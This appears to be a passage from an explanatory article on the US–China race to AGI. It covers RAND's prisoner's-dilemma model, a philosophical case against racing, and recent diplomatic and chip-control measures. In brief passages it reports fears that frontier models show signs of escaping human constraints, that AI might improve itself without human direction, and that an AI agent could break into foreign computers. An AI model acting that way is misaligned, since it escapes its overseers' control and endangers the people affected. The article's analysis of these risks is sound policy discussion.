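Some Chinese commentators, like their American counterparts, say competition keeps AI labs from slowing down. Liu Dian of Fudan University wrote in September, in 华尔街见闻's *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* ("The 'referee' doesn't want to call a time-out for Amodei"), that the American labs sincerely want everyone to slow down but that none wants to be first. He considers an international agreement to halt development unrealistic for now because the countries don't trust one another enough. Qi expects AI research to become fully automated unless safety concerns or regulation prevent it, because a company can't keep relying on human researchers once a rival has doubled its efficiency with AI.

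Chinese officials have also expressed fear of losing control of AI. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This makes it more plausible that China would match an American slowdown, but it is not a promise to do so. The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot come from a lack of chips and training material, so they aren't evidence that either lab is willing to wait.

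### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less effort to reduce risk. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

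By accelerating alone, a country therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30%, so the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If *c* is 10, accelerating alone is worth 72, compared with 70 if both hold back. Both countries therefore accelerate and each ends up with 60, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 20, accelerating alone is worth only 62, so holding back together is stable.

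Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, however large *c* is. It will suffer *c* in any case, and by accelerating it gets its 50% chance back. The China argument follows this logic, which assumes that a second racing country adds no danger. If a second racing country increased each country's loss by 15, more than the gain of 12, a country would do better to hold back even against a rival certain to race. Abraham and colleagues list this change as a possible extension of their model.

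They also consider a race with many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and each country earns something from AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 10 again and each country must keep to one pace. A country that accelerates alone then gains 2 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, holding back together is stable as long as the baseline pace earns at least about 0.2 more per round than accelerating alone, perhaps because haste causes damaging accidents. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 2. So cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer. If countries can change pace, the threat of retaliation can also hold them back, but only if each can detect when the other has accelerated.

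In the model, the countries are equals with the same beliefs about the danger, but in reality the United States is ahead. If a country has a large lead, being careful might reduce its chance of winning only slightly, which would weaken its reason to race, but with a small lead the reduction could be large.

### The case against racing

*Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes the pro-racing view on three points that fit this model well. They argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, partly because it could destabilise nuclear deterrence and make safety research less effective, which would make *c* larger. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser, which would make *A* − *B* smaller. They also think cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the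 benefits with much less risk.

The race so far supports their doubt about the prize. American labs have led since 2023, but Chinese labs are still only months behind. Qi worries, though, that American labs are blocking imitation while using their own best models to build better ones, which could turn a fairly stable lag into a lasting difference in the speed of progress. He says there isn't yet enough evidence that this has happened. If it does, the lead will be worth more, but the United States will also have more time to spare for safety.

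Cooperation is the hardest of the three points to defend, because neither country can yet verify what the other's labs are doing. Amodei puts global coordination last in his plan partly for this reason. But racing isn't safe just because a treaty is hard to reach. If the main danger is that a lab loses control of its AI, an American company that wins by cutting its testing short could cause the disaster itself.

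### What governments have done

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Liu had proposed a similar crisis channel that month. If an AI agent broke into computers in another country, technicians could use such a channel to establish what had happened before either government mistook the break-in for a deliberate attack.

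Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

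| Measure | What it covers | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Discussion of risks and accidents | No |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | Human control and unspecified guardrails | No |
| China's planned AI legislation, announced in November | Safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems | Possibly, if a model has to meet them before further training |
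| China's proposed export controls, October | Transfers abroad of 23 AI technologies | Not within China |
| US chip controls | Chinese companies' access to advanced chips | Yes, but only in China |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, November | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks | No limit proposed so far |

China's proposed export controls could slow the spread of some Chinese technology, but they exempt technology that is already public and promise simpler licences for open-source exports. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed Britain's compact, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to reach agreement on the compact. A strict rule on human control could slow AI self-improvement, depending on what governments decided the rule required.

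The US has both loosened and tightened its chip controls. In January, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips would be reviewed case by case, after Trump had said he would allow H200 sales. At the end of May, South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* reported a move to keep more advanced chips from Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The rule on overseas data centres followed in November and took effect on the 19th, the last day of the Shenzhen summit. These controls give American labs more time to wait, but they may also make China less willing to agree to a common limit, especially one that would fix the American lead in place.
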